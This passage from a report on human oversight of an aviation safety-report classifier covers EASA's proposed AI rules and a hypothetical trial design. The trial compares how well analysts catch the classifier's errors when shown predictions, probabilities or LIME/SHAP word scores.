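By this test, the same classifier could need different treatment in different offices. If an analyst reads every report and uses the classifier only to suggest codes, the analyst may be verifying its output fully. If the office reads only the 160 flagged reports, it relies on the classifier's output for the other 9,840 without checking it. Showing LIME highlights on the 160 would not change that. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and a hurried analyst who accepts most suggestions provides little independent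 checking.

Formal rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in the aviation areas that the EU's AI Act identifies, and expects that they could later extend to others. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list aircraft operators among those affected, but that listing doesn't show which of an operator's tools are covered.

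EASA (2026) has also proposed a new issue of its concept paper that adds symbolic AI, which includes methods based on logical rules. Ryan notes that a system for analysing safety reports was among ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in an EASA competition. None of these documents sets requirements for US offices, so a US office would need to ask the FAA what it must do.

### A trial with safety analysts

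An office could test whether word scores help by giving analysts the same work with different kinds of assistance. Forty analysts might each code 80 reports, 20 under each of these conditions:

- no AI;
- the classifier's prediction;
- the prediction and its calibrated probability;
- the prediction and word scores from either SHAP or LIME, chosen in advance.

Different analysts would see each report under different conditions, so that no condition had easier reports than the others. They would work through the conditions in different orders, because people get faster with practice and may learn how the classifier tends to behave. As in ordinary work, nobody would tell them after each report whether they were right.

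The classifier should be wrong about five of the 20 reports in each condition, and these should be real mistakes it made on reports outside its training data. If the researchers attached a wrong label themselves, the highlighting might not match it and the error would be too easy to spot. Some errors should be missed hazards, which analysts rarely get a chance to correct. One error in four is more than many offices would see and could make analysts unusually suspicious, but a lower rate would require many more reports.

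Before the trial, three other experts would code all the reports independently, without seeing the classifier's predictions, then discuss any disagreements. Reports on which they still disagreed would be analysed separately, because nobody could fairly call an analyst's answer on those reports wrong.

The main measures would be errors caught, correct predictions rejected and time per report. An analyst catches an error by correctly labeling a report that the classifier got wrong. The researchers can also count how many of these reports analysts label correctly without AI, which shows how many errors they would have avoided by themselves. A questionnaire could ask analysts how much they trusted the classifier, to see whether trust rises along with correct decisions.

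Each condition would produce 200 decisions on wrong predictions and 600 on correct ones. If all decisions were independent, the trial would have about an 87% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught. Decisions by the same analyst or about the same report are related, so the researchers would need to allow for this when choosing the final sample size.

Suppose analysts caught 90 errors and rejected 24 correct predictions with the prediction alone, caught 110 and rejected 27 with the probability, and caught 95 and rejected 18 with LIME. They would then have labelled 666 reports correctly with the prediction alone, 683 with the probability and 677 with LIME. Of the 11 correct labels LIME added over the prediction alone, five would come from catching more errors and six from rejecting fewer correct predictions. If all three displays took the same time to use, an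 office worried about missed hazards would do better to show the probability.
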